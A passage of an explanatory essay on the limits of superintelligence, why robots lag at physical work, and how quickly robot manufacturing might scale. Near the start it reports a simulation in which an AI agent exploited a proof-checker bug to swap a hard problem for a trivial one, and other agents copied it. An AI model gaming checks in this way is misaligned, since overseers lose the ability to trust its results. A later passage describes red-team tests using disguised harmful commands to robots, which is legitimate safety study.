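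Bad ideas can spread through such a group as easily as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a bug in the proof-checking program. The bug let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Disagreement within an AI group may therefore be enough to reveal a mistake, but this helps little if the group has no way to act on it.

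### Can many ordinary minds replace an exceptional one?

Chan and colleagues concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. One reason is that small differences in skill multiply over a long project. In an example from Second Thoughts, a weaker programmer makes a plan with twice as many steps and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. If there were five levels of planning and the weaker programmer lost a factor of two at each, the project would take 32 times as long.

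The essay illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. We can find how far the fly goes by calculating the length of each trip and summing the infinite series, or we can notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A large team could divide up the steps of the long method, but one person who noticed the short method would still finish first.

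Some discoveries may depend even more on individual ability. Second Thoughts gives the example of general relativity, which physicists did not need in order to explain the observations of the time. Without Einstein, they might have discovered it much later. This is weak evidence because nobody can check what would have happened, but it suggests that a field full of competent people can miss an idea for a long time.

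A 1999 chess game is a useful test of a crowd against an exceptional mind. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played over the internet against the World Team, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The details of the game suggest that a crowd's strength depends partly on how well it is organised. An earlier online crowd had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov in 1996, but the 1999 team was much better organised. Four young chess stars recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared record of the team's analysis so that people would not repeat each other's work. After move 50 the game was still a theoretical draw. On move 54, the three other official analysts all recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the team voted for Krush's suggestion, which lost.

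So the team had found a good move and failed to choose it. Nobody could check the options reliably, because the position had seven pieces and the complete endgame tables available in 1999 covered only positions with fewer pieces. The contest was also not simply Kasparov against the team, because the team used chess computers, and Kasparov consulted two advisers and read the team's discussion forum during the game.

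Numbers are worth much more when a group can check its members' ideas. Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in 10,000 of finding the crucial idea. With 20,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86 per cent. If the group can recognise the right idea, it has probably solved the problem. If it can't, the idea is lost among 19,999 others, as the drawing moves were lost in the vote. And if no copy has any chance of finding the idea, it makes no difference how many copies there are.

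Genewein and colleagues respond to doubts about whether many copies would add up to superintelligence by imagining millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster. They find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence, even though no single system was above human level. The extra speed makes their reply stronger. When each step of a proof depends on the one before, a million copies may not help much, but a copy that runs 100 times as fast can finish in a hundredth of the time.

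Speed still wouldn't guarantee insight, since someone who would never think of general relativity in one lifetime might not think of it in a hundred. Genewein and colleagues themselves leave open whether groups would be superhuman at most tasks or only at a fairly narrow set.

A huge number of fast office-level AIs would probably outperform any human organisation at work they could divide up and check, such as searching software for security flaws. They would be much less certain to do so at work that depends on rare insight or on judgements nobody can verify. Superintelligence must outperform organisations at virtually all tasks, so office-level AI would not automatically qualify. It might still help to build something that did. Bostrom thought each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

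### Levels in between

Genewein and colleagues say that an AI at expert level in every field would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, even though it would fall short of their own bar. They also consider a higher bar, at which adding a large group of people to the AI would no longer improve its results. That bar could be much harder to reach, because people with good AI tools may become far more capable.

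Second Thoughts uses "intermediate superintelligence" for AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. It predicts that the period of intermediate superintelligence will be messy and last years, if not decades. Small gains in skill multiply, so a new model may suddenly be able to do a task its predecessor could not, but harder tasks would remain out of reach. Much of AI research is routine work or waiting for results, which a smarter researcher cannot always shorten.

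How much a superintelligent AI would speed up AI research depends on how often human researchers overlook discoveries they could already have made. If they rarely do, progress needs a long series of experiments, and the essay suggests the AI might be only three times as productive as people. If they often do, the AI could skip many of the experiments and might be a thousand times as productive. The essay leaves both possibilities open.

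It also speculates that there may be less room above human ability in complex, open-ended work. Computers are vastly better than people at multiplication and better by a smaller margin at chess, and when the essay appeared they were still far worse at software engineering. But GPT-4 was then among the newest models, and AI has since become much better at programming, so the pattern may only have reflected the order in which computers became good at these tasks.

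### Limits on any intelligence

Greater intelligence cannot make every problem easy. For some problems, known exact methods take twice as much work for each item added. A computer a million times as powerful could handle only about 20 more items, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Chess is similarly hard. Complete tables now cover endings with seven pieces, but a game starts with 32, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess.

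A superintelligence could still beat every human, because good approximations are often enough and the known mathematical limits frequently apply only to the worst cases. But often the only way to learn how good an approximation is possible is to find one and try it. We therefore cannot tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing.

A lack of data is another limit. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

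Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler tasks count for more because their programs are shorter. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

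No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as an upper limit on intelligence. Even AIXI starts without knowing which world it is in and has to learn by observing and experimenting. It makes the best use of data on average but can still be wrong. If two diseases cause the same symptoms and nobody has done the blood test that distinguishes them, even the most intelligent possible doctor can only estimate the odds of each.

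Getting the missing data often means waiting for physical events. Organisms, economies and the weather are too complex to simulate precisely for long, so a superintelligence would sometimes have to observe them in real time. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly its designers think. If a project needs a year of thought followed by a year of waiting, even an infinitely fast mind could only halve the total time.

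## Why is physical work harder for AI than desk work?

Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard, such as chess or algebra, are often easy to program computers to do, while things a small child does without thinking, such as picking up a cup, are very hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and offered an evolutionary explanation. Animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had that long to refine them, while abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. On this view, people are very good at seeing and moving and rather poor at reasoning, but don't notice because the older skills are unconscious.

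This was good evidence about the programs of the 1980s, because programmers wrote them as explicit rules and nobody can write down rules for an ability they use unconsciously. It is weaker evidence about systems that learn from examples, which need no such rules. Evolutionary age is also a poor guide to the order of progress. Recognising objects by sight is far older than speech, yet computers could label photographs years before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Chatbots could do that before any robot could reliably clear an unfamiliar table, but the supply of examples explains this lag in physical skill at least as well as evolutionary age does. The internet contains huge numbers of pictures and sentences but almost no record of the forces in a hand as it turns a key.

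Part of the argument still holds. If evolution has been refining hands and eyes for so long, humans set a very high standard in physical work, and a baby is born with abilities that a robot has to learn. This is a reason to expect physical work to take AI longer, but we can't use it to estimate how much longer.

### From camera images to motor commands

Most specialised robot models are now vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and an instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on these and related systems. Developers take a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots. They hope that what it learned about mugs and sinks will help when someone tells the robot to put the mug in the sink.

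At each moment *t*, the model assigns probabilities to possible short sequences of movements:

π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), where Aₜ = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁)

*I* stands for the camera images, *ℓ* for the instruction and *q* for the current positions of the robot's joints. Each *a* is one command to the motors, and *H* is the number of commands in the sequence, which researchers call an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the cameras take new pictures and the model produces another chunk.

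Planning several movements at once, in chunks, lets a model that may run only a few times a second control a robot that needs commands tens of times a second. It also gives small errors fewer chances to build up. But the robot spends part of each chunk acting on an old picture, so it may react late when a glass starts to slip.

Many models produce a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in steps into a smooth movement. Developers use this method because a task often has several good solutions. A gripper can approach a mug from the left or the right, but the average of those two movements might drive it into the mug.

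*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this type from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion adjustable numbers, 860 million of them in a smaller network that produces the movements. A planning model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into subtasks such as opening the fridge door. Another model draws a picture of how the scene should look a moment later. The picture can show details the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle.

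### How robots learn

The main source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot through a task by remote control. A computer records the camera images and the commands at each moment, and training adjusts the model until it produces similar commands from similar images. Each hour of this data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of robot time.

Video of people at work is cheaper to collect than robot recordings, because it needs no robot. But it contains no motor commands, so developers have to make up for them in one of two ways. They can estimate the hand movements from the video, or they can train a model to predict what happens next in the video and then use a smaller set of robot recordings to teach it to control a robot.

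Simulation lets a virtual robot practise in a computer model of a room, without people or physical robots. Thousands of copies can run at once, and nothing breaks. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), a language model generated thousands of simulated trials for Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's newest robot model, from a camera recording of one real scene.

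Robots can also learn by trial and error. In Physical Intelligence's method RECAP, a second network estimates how well an attempt is going, and the robot learns to prefer actions that turned out better than expected. The training combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human experts. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and assembling boxes, RECAP more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

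Even recordings of failures can be useful if the model can distinguish them from successes. Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. Users can then ask the robot for a fast, high-quality performance with no mistakes. Without such labels, a model trained on mixed recordings would learn to imitate a blend of good and bad technique.

### The shortage of data

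Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared robot experience with the time a person would need to read a language model's training text. Suppose the text is 15 trillion tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and the reader gets through 250 words a minute without ever stopping. The reading would take

(15 × 10¹² × 0.75) / (250 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 85,600 years

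Robot datasets are tiny by this measure.

| Training data | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| π0, robot recordings (2024) | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA, robot recordings (2026) | about 20,000 | 2.3 |
| GR00T N1.7, video of people (2026) | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, real-world movements (2026) | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | about 750 million | about 85,000 |

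The figures for π0 and GR00T come from Kadam and Parsa, who also quote "tens of thousands of hours" for a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence. The figures for the other two robot models come from *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Even Xiaomi's dataset is about 7,500 times smaller than the text.

The comparison is crude because an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are different kinds of experience. An hour of video holds far more raw data than an hour of reading, but a robot that spends an hour folding towels at one table learns little about anything else. In experiments with RT-1, an early robot model, the diversity of the training data mattered more than the amount.

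A child is awake for about 25,000 hours in its first five years, a quarter of Xiaomi's total, and by then can handle most household objects. Robots are therefore short of data partly because they learn slowly from the data they have. LingBot-VLA, for instance, trained on 130 further demonstrations of each task before it was tested. Evolution gives the child a head start, and this part of Moravec's explanation still matters.

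Robot data is growing fast, though. The largest total in the table is ten times π0's, and it comes from a model released less than two years later. At that rate, robot data would catch up with text in about seven years. More spending could speed this up, since 750 million hours of teleoperation at $20 an hour would cost $15 billion in wages, which the largest technology companies could afford. They would also need the robots, and enough different places and tasks to keep the recordings from being repetitive.

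Human video may provide some of that variety. The robot company Figure says its Helix 2.5 model completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9 per cent for a version trained without its dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. These are the company's own figures, but the difference is large.

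Knowledge from the internet seems to help less with physical work than with desk work. Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 by leaving out different kinds of training data. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and places mattered more in unfamiliar homes.

### Touch and hands

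Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argues that more video will not give today's humanoid robots human dexterity. People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands, and video doesn't record it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares this with one robot hand that has 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, that has 94.

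Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, according to the same essay, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow dexterous hand only 4. Industrial robot arms are far stronger than people, but they get their strength from large motors that would not fit in a finger.

The best reply to Brooks is that people can handle objects with little or no sense of touch. People with anaesthetised fingertips fumble and grip too hard, but they can still pick up a full glass. Some amputees farm or weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and almost no feeling. A great deal of manual work therefore doesn't need a human hand, provided the mind controlling the hook is as adaptable as a person's.

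Touch matters most where the worker can't see. A plumber tightening a nut behind a basin has to feel whether the thread has caught, and a better camera is little help with a hidden nut. People with hooks or numb fingers would struggle too. Builders could avoid some of this difficulty in new buildings by putting fittings where a machine can reach them, but existing pipes will stay where they are for decades.

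Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2 model, controlling a humanoid with five-fingered hands, succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Starting a thread depends much more on feel than undoing one does, so the gap fits Brooks's argument. But the same model completed 89.6 per cent of precise insertions with a simple two-fingered gripper, so some exact work may need good positioning more than a human-like hand.

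Developers are also trying to give robots a sense of touch. Infobae reports that Google trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on a dataset that different robots can share, with 5,000 hours of touch-based handling. Inference Magazine describes British government research on electronic skin and artificial muscles. AI could suggest designs for these, but somebody still has to build the skin and test whether it survives a month of hard use.

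### Simulation and the real world

An accurate simulation would make the data shortage much less serious, since a robot could easily practise in it for a million hours. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one very rough carpet, so the engineers bought a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics simulated a warehouse assuming that workers would always go to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference had a huge effect on performance.

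Physical contact is particularly hard to simulate. A small error in the friction between finger and cloth can change whether a shirt unfolds or slips away, while the same error may hardly affect a robot walking across a floor. Models can also score well in simulation without learning the task well. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

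Developers can respond by varying the simulated friction, lighting and objects, so that the real world resembles just another variation. They can also build the simulation from recordings of the actual workplace. Apptronik, the company whose robots Google tested in car factories, says its models lost very little performance when they moved from the laboratory to the factories. Desk-work AI may help robotics most by improving simulators, because writing a simulator is desk work, although checking one still means comparing it with real cloth and floors.

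### Reliability

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99 per cent of the time. If a single failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. To finish 99 jobs in 100, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.99 per cent of the time.

Robots can do much better than this calculation suggests if they notice mistakes and try again. If the same robot noticed nine failures in ten and could always repeat the step, it would finish about 90 per cent of jobs. Desk-work AI has an advantage because it can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A robot can't restore a glass it has broken, and if it needs an extra hour to fix a burst pipe, the kitchen may flood in the meantime.

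Google's best factory result illustrates the difficulty. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, Apollo 2 humanoids controlled by Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that they succeeded 96 per cent of the time. If that figure counts single brackets, a robot that placed 1,000 a day would make 40 mistakes a day, which someone else would have to find.

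Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, expects the last 4 per cent to be hard to eliminate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, adds that developers must choose between the highest accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many. This is a serious problem for general-purpose robots, because work such as plumbing requires both.

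### Working near people

A chatbot's mistake usually hurts someone only if a person acts on it, but a robot arm can injure someone directly. Factories have traditionally put strong robots behind fences to protect workers. A home robot can't work behind a fence, and one weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to lift a boiler.

The planning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can stop the robot whenever someone approaches (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This makes the robot safer, but a robot that kept stopping would get little done in a busy kitchen. The newer version adjusts the robot's path while it moves. In Google's own tests, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and by 43 per cent with people nearby.

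Instructions given to a robot can be dangerous. The research group Robocurve put a doll representing a baby next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that was not the bread. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots in the group's tests exceeded the accepted level of risk 27 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent when the researchers blurred the camera images. Google says its newest system resists about 99 per cent of such disguised requests. But the results with blurred images suggest that a robot can also misjudge a situation simply because its lens is dirty.

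### What the best robots can do

Robots have improved very quickly since September 2026, and some of the improvement came from general language models that were not built to control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Language models now hold the first two places in Playground's ranking.

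| System and test | Who ran it | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorting brackets | Google and partners | Two car factories | 96% |
| Helix 2.5, whole household tasks | Figure | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ember-0 | XDOF | 16 real two-armed tasks | 41.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, AA-Robotics-Sim | Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid, new scenes | 61% |
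| π0.5, unseen tasks | Outside researchers | Tasks absent from its training | 24% |

The tests differ too much to rank their percentages, but the results suggest that robots succeed most often when a company has prepared them for one repetitive job in a known place.

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tried each of its 16 tasks 30 times on real robots. The previous version of Astra had scored 19.6 per cent two months earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that the new model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Other systems had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

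In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice runs per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse, but they placed only five dishes in a dishwasher rack in 90 trials and got no laundry into a washing machine. When they did move a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

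The same pattern appears on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Understanding Robots found that the original Astra did very well at tasks such as arranging numbered tiles to form the largest possible number, but badly at tasks that needed precise movement. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly came first overall, though it might not have if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks. A language model's general knowledge clearly helps a robot decide what to do, but so far it helps much less with making precise movements.

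Some of AI's weakness at physical work comes from the software that connects the model to the motors. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time and took a median of four minutes. The average computing cost fell from $164 to about $13, which is still high for this task.

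Specialised models can do some tasks without being trained specifically for them. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never done laundry, and did as well as expert operators controlling that robot remotely who were trying the task on it for the first time. This is a lower standard than a person folding a shirt by hand. The model also learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer after step-by-step spoken coaching.

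Robot models have done less well in outside tests on unfamiliar tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that the older π0.5 averaged 24 per cent on tasks absent from its training. It could turn off a light but failed to close a laptop. Even on tasks from its training, its scores ranged from 100 per cent at taking meat off a grill to zero at placing cups. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost test with real robots, an older method scored 18 per cent under familiar conditions and 8 per cent under unfamiliar ones.

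### Demonstrations and paid work

A demonstration shows that a robot has done a task at least once, but a paying customer needs the robot to keep doing it at a reasonable cost. Videos can also make robots look faster and more reliable than they are. One clip of a partner's robot in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) is labeled in its caption as running at twice real speed.

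A few companies have put such models to work. *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (中村, 2026) reports that Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's AI to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and that another company, Ultra, works with Physical Intelligence on packing warehouse orders. Users still have to connect the model to their own robots, test it on site and deal with its failures. According to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), the company had no revenue in October, although investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. The Mercedes-Benz trial took place on working production lines, but Google describes it as a pilot.

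Robots that mainly move around are further ahead than robots that handle objects. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than ten US cities, and Amazon has over a million mobile robots in its warehouses. Driving is easier to automate because a car has few controls and needs no sense of touch, and human drivers can supply large amounts of data by driving. These businesses show that AI can do paid physical work, but they are weak evidence about whether it can do jobs that involve a lot of handling, such as plumbing.

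### Would a desk-work AI learn physical work easily?

Optimists have a good argument that hand skills are easier to learn than they look. Most of these skills consist of movements that last only a second or two, such as a grasp or a small turn of the wrist. A thousand robot arms that each tried one grasp every five seconds would make about 17 million attempts a day. A camera can usually detect whether the object left the table, so the robots could score many of their own attempts.

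Google once built an "arm farm" of this kind and later closed it. That is only weak evidence against the idea, because those robots lacked today's models and had to learn almost everything from practice. A stronger objection is that mass practice works best when the scene is easy to reset. A block can be put back on a table 17 million times, but it isn't practical to supply 17 million leaking taps. A robot that practises on blocks may not learn what a corroded nut feels like just before it breaks.

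Office work, like manual trades, depends on tacit knowledge, so an AI that could do every office job would already have learned a great deal that nobody wrote down. This is a persuasive reason to think AI would be able to learn the tacit knowledge in manual trades, which sceptics often treat as a special obstacle. But the information it would need to learn from is different. An office worker picks up unwritten rules mostly from conversations and documents, which a computer can receive in full, while an apprentice learns much of a trade by working with their hands.

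In a reply to Inference Magazine's essay, one reader argues that a capable enough AI would not need years of robotics research. People can control an unfamiliar robot well after a few hours' practice, so an AI that learned as well as a person could take over the controls. Its only limit would be the robot's body, and remote-controlled robots have been doing housework for years.

Current systems fall well short of that. Rao, quoted in XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*, says robots still pause to work out their next movement and learn much less efficiently than people, who can change what they do after one mistake. So the gap between desk work and physical work depends heavily on how AI masters desk work. If it learns new jobs as quickly as a person, it should soon be able to control most existing robots, though it could not make up for sensors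 they lack. If it needs thousands of examples to learn each office job, it will probably need thousands to learn plumbing too.

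## How fast could robots be built and change the physical economy?

Suppose software could control a robot tomorrow as well as a skilled person controls their own hands. People would still do almost all the plumbing for some years, because there would be far too few robots to take over. The speed of change would depend on how quickly factories could make robots, and how quickly the industries that supply the necessary metal, chips and electricity could grow.

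### Robots today

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). The total grew by 9 per cent, and at that rate it would double about every eight years. China has about 2 million of these robots and accounts for 54 per cent of new installations, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

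Humanoid robots are much rarer. The blog Live in the Future estimates that 16,000 were installed in 2025, while the five largest manufacturers have announced factories that could together make over 100,000 a year. *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) forecasts demand for 30,000 in 2026 in the bank's base case. UBS expects only a small proportion of them to do even simple tasks by themselves, outside entertainment and robot training.

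Existing suppliers could support more than that. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* gives a rule of thumb that a humanoid needs roughly the same components as four industrial arms, so the parts for the 500,000 arms installed in 2023 would have made about 125,000 humanoids. Melonee Wise, a former executive at the robot maker Agility Robotics, says in the same article that the bigger problem is a lack of customers who need thousands of robots in one building. Low demand also keeps prices high. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, and explains that suppliers will not invest in mass production until orders grow.

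Good control software would solve most of the demand problem, so current sales are a poor guide to what would happen afterwards. Recent growth is no better a guide. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extrapolates it to about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but warns that this growth is probably anomalous.

### From directed workers to robot factories

The research organisation Forethought has studied what would happen if robots could make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

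In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch what they do and advise them as they work. Forethought estimates that this could double the output of the average worker, that better management could triple the output of the average firm, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together, these changes could multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to ten.

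This is probably too high for a quick change, because the most productive firms often have better machines as well as better managers. Forethought allows for this only by assuming that AI would raise the average firm to a very good level rather than to the very best. More workers also need more materials. Twice as many bricklayers, for example, need twice as many bricks.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole could produce everything in it, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, but the equipment in later factories wouldn't have to be.

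The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny components. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for robots. The analogy shows that fast replication is physically possible, but it is weak evidence that machines could rebuild an entire industrial economy at that speed, because flies eat food that other organisms have grown and don't have to make computer chips.

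### How long would a doubling take?

Forethought's main estimate divides the value of factories and machines by the value they produce in a year. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought prints billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same):

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought then shortens this to a year or less, because robots could work all night and AI could manage the factories better.

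A second estimate starts from the price of a humanoid. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But new robots eventually need new factories, and building those in a few weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this, and for cheaper design and management, brings the estimate back to about a year. That figure is only rough, since Forethought gives "a few years" at the end of its appendix.

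Both calculations assume today's physical technology, unlimited AI labour that can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and no serious shortage of raw materials. If robots also become cheaper to make, the doublings speed up. In the US economy as a whole, costs have halved for about every three doublings of production. Suppose the first three doublings of the robot population take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would then take

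3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years

instead of nine. Continued forever, this series would produce infinitely many robots within six years, so at some point shortages of energy or materials would have to slow it down.

One weakness of the manufacturing estimate is that many factories make things like breakfast cereal, which are no use for building more factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, summarises the results for general readers, and his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details. He looks for the largest growth rate *g* at which the economy can supply itself:

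x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed for growth. With robots doing all the work and factories running around the clock, the economy doubles in about a year, even with no new technology.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time in years |
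|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 |

Each row also includes the costs in the rows above it. The price of robots doesn't change the result much, because robots would be a small part of all the equipment such an economy needs.

These figures assume an economy already arranged for growth, unlike today's. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of US output, but it would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 2, Binder calculates how quickly today's economy could become that one. If half of all output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If new equipment came into use without delay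 and living standards stayed at today's level, there would be about 20 million robots after four years. That is seven or eight doublings of the current number of humanoids, which is possible only because ordinary factories would make the first ones.

Binder's figures also cast doubt on Forethought's first stage. A later summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". Binder calculates that even with full automation and factories running around the clock, raising energy production eightfold would take about five years. Reaching tenfold output sooner would require using energy much more efficiently.

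### What might block the loop

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold without more workers, because everyone who had been doing the other 19 could help with that one. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if those people can do the remaining task. Former accountants, for example, would need training, or at least good instructions from an AI, to find a loose connector behind a boiler.

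Materials can run short too. Binder thinks cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at present costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. Mining for metals matters less because it is only a small part of all production.

Chips may be a more serious problem. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not speed them up enough. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment required, but says he has not investigated them in detail. A chip shortage could still limit production, because a robot is useless without its control chip, even if the chip accounts for 1 per cent of its price. Input-output tables with a few hundred industries may also fail to show a shortage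 of one specialised machine.

A lack of demand is less likely to stop growth early, because bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Governments could forbid robot factories, but Binder expects some country to allow them, because a country that did would soon be much richer and better armed than those that didn't.

### Why the software loop would probably come first

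Forethought expects AI to automate AI research before it automates physical production. Research on AI covers a narrower range of tasks, leaves plenty of records to learn from, and takes place entirely on computers. Once a company has trained a capable AI, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

Robots would also take longer to improve than software. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. Each improved robot has to be manufactured, while a new version of a program can replace the old one overnight. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for a feedback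 loop in algorithms.

So for a time, AI could be far more intelligent than people but have few robots. How much it could change the economy in the meantime depends on how well intelligence can make up for a shortage of physical equipment and labour.

### When intelligence needs something to work with

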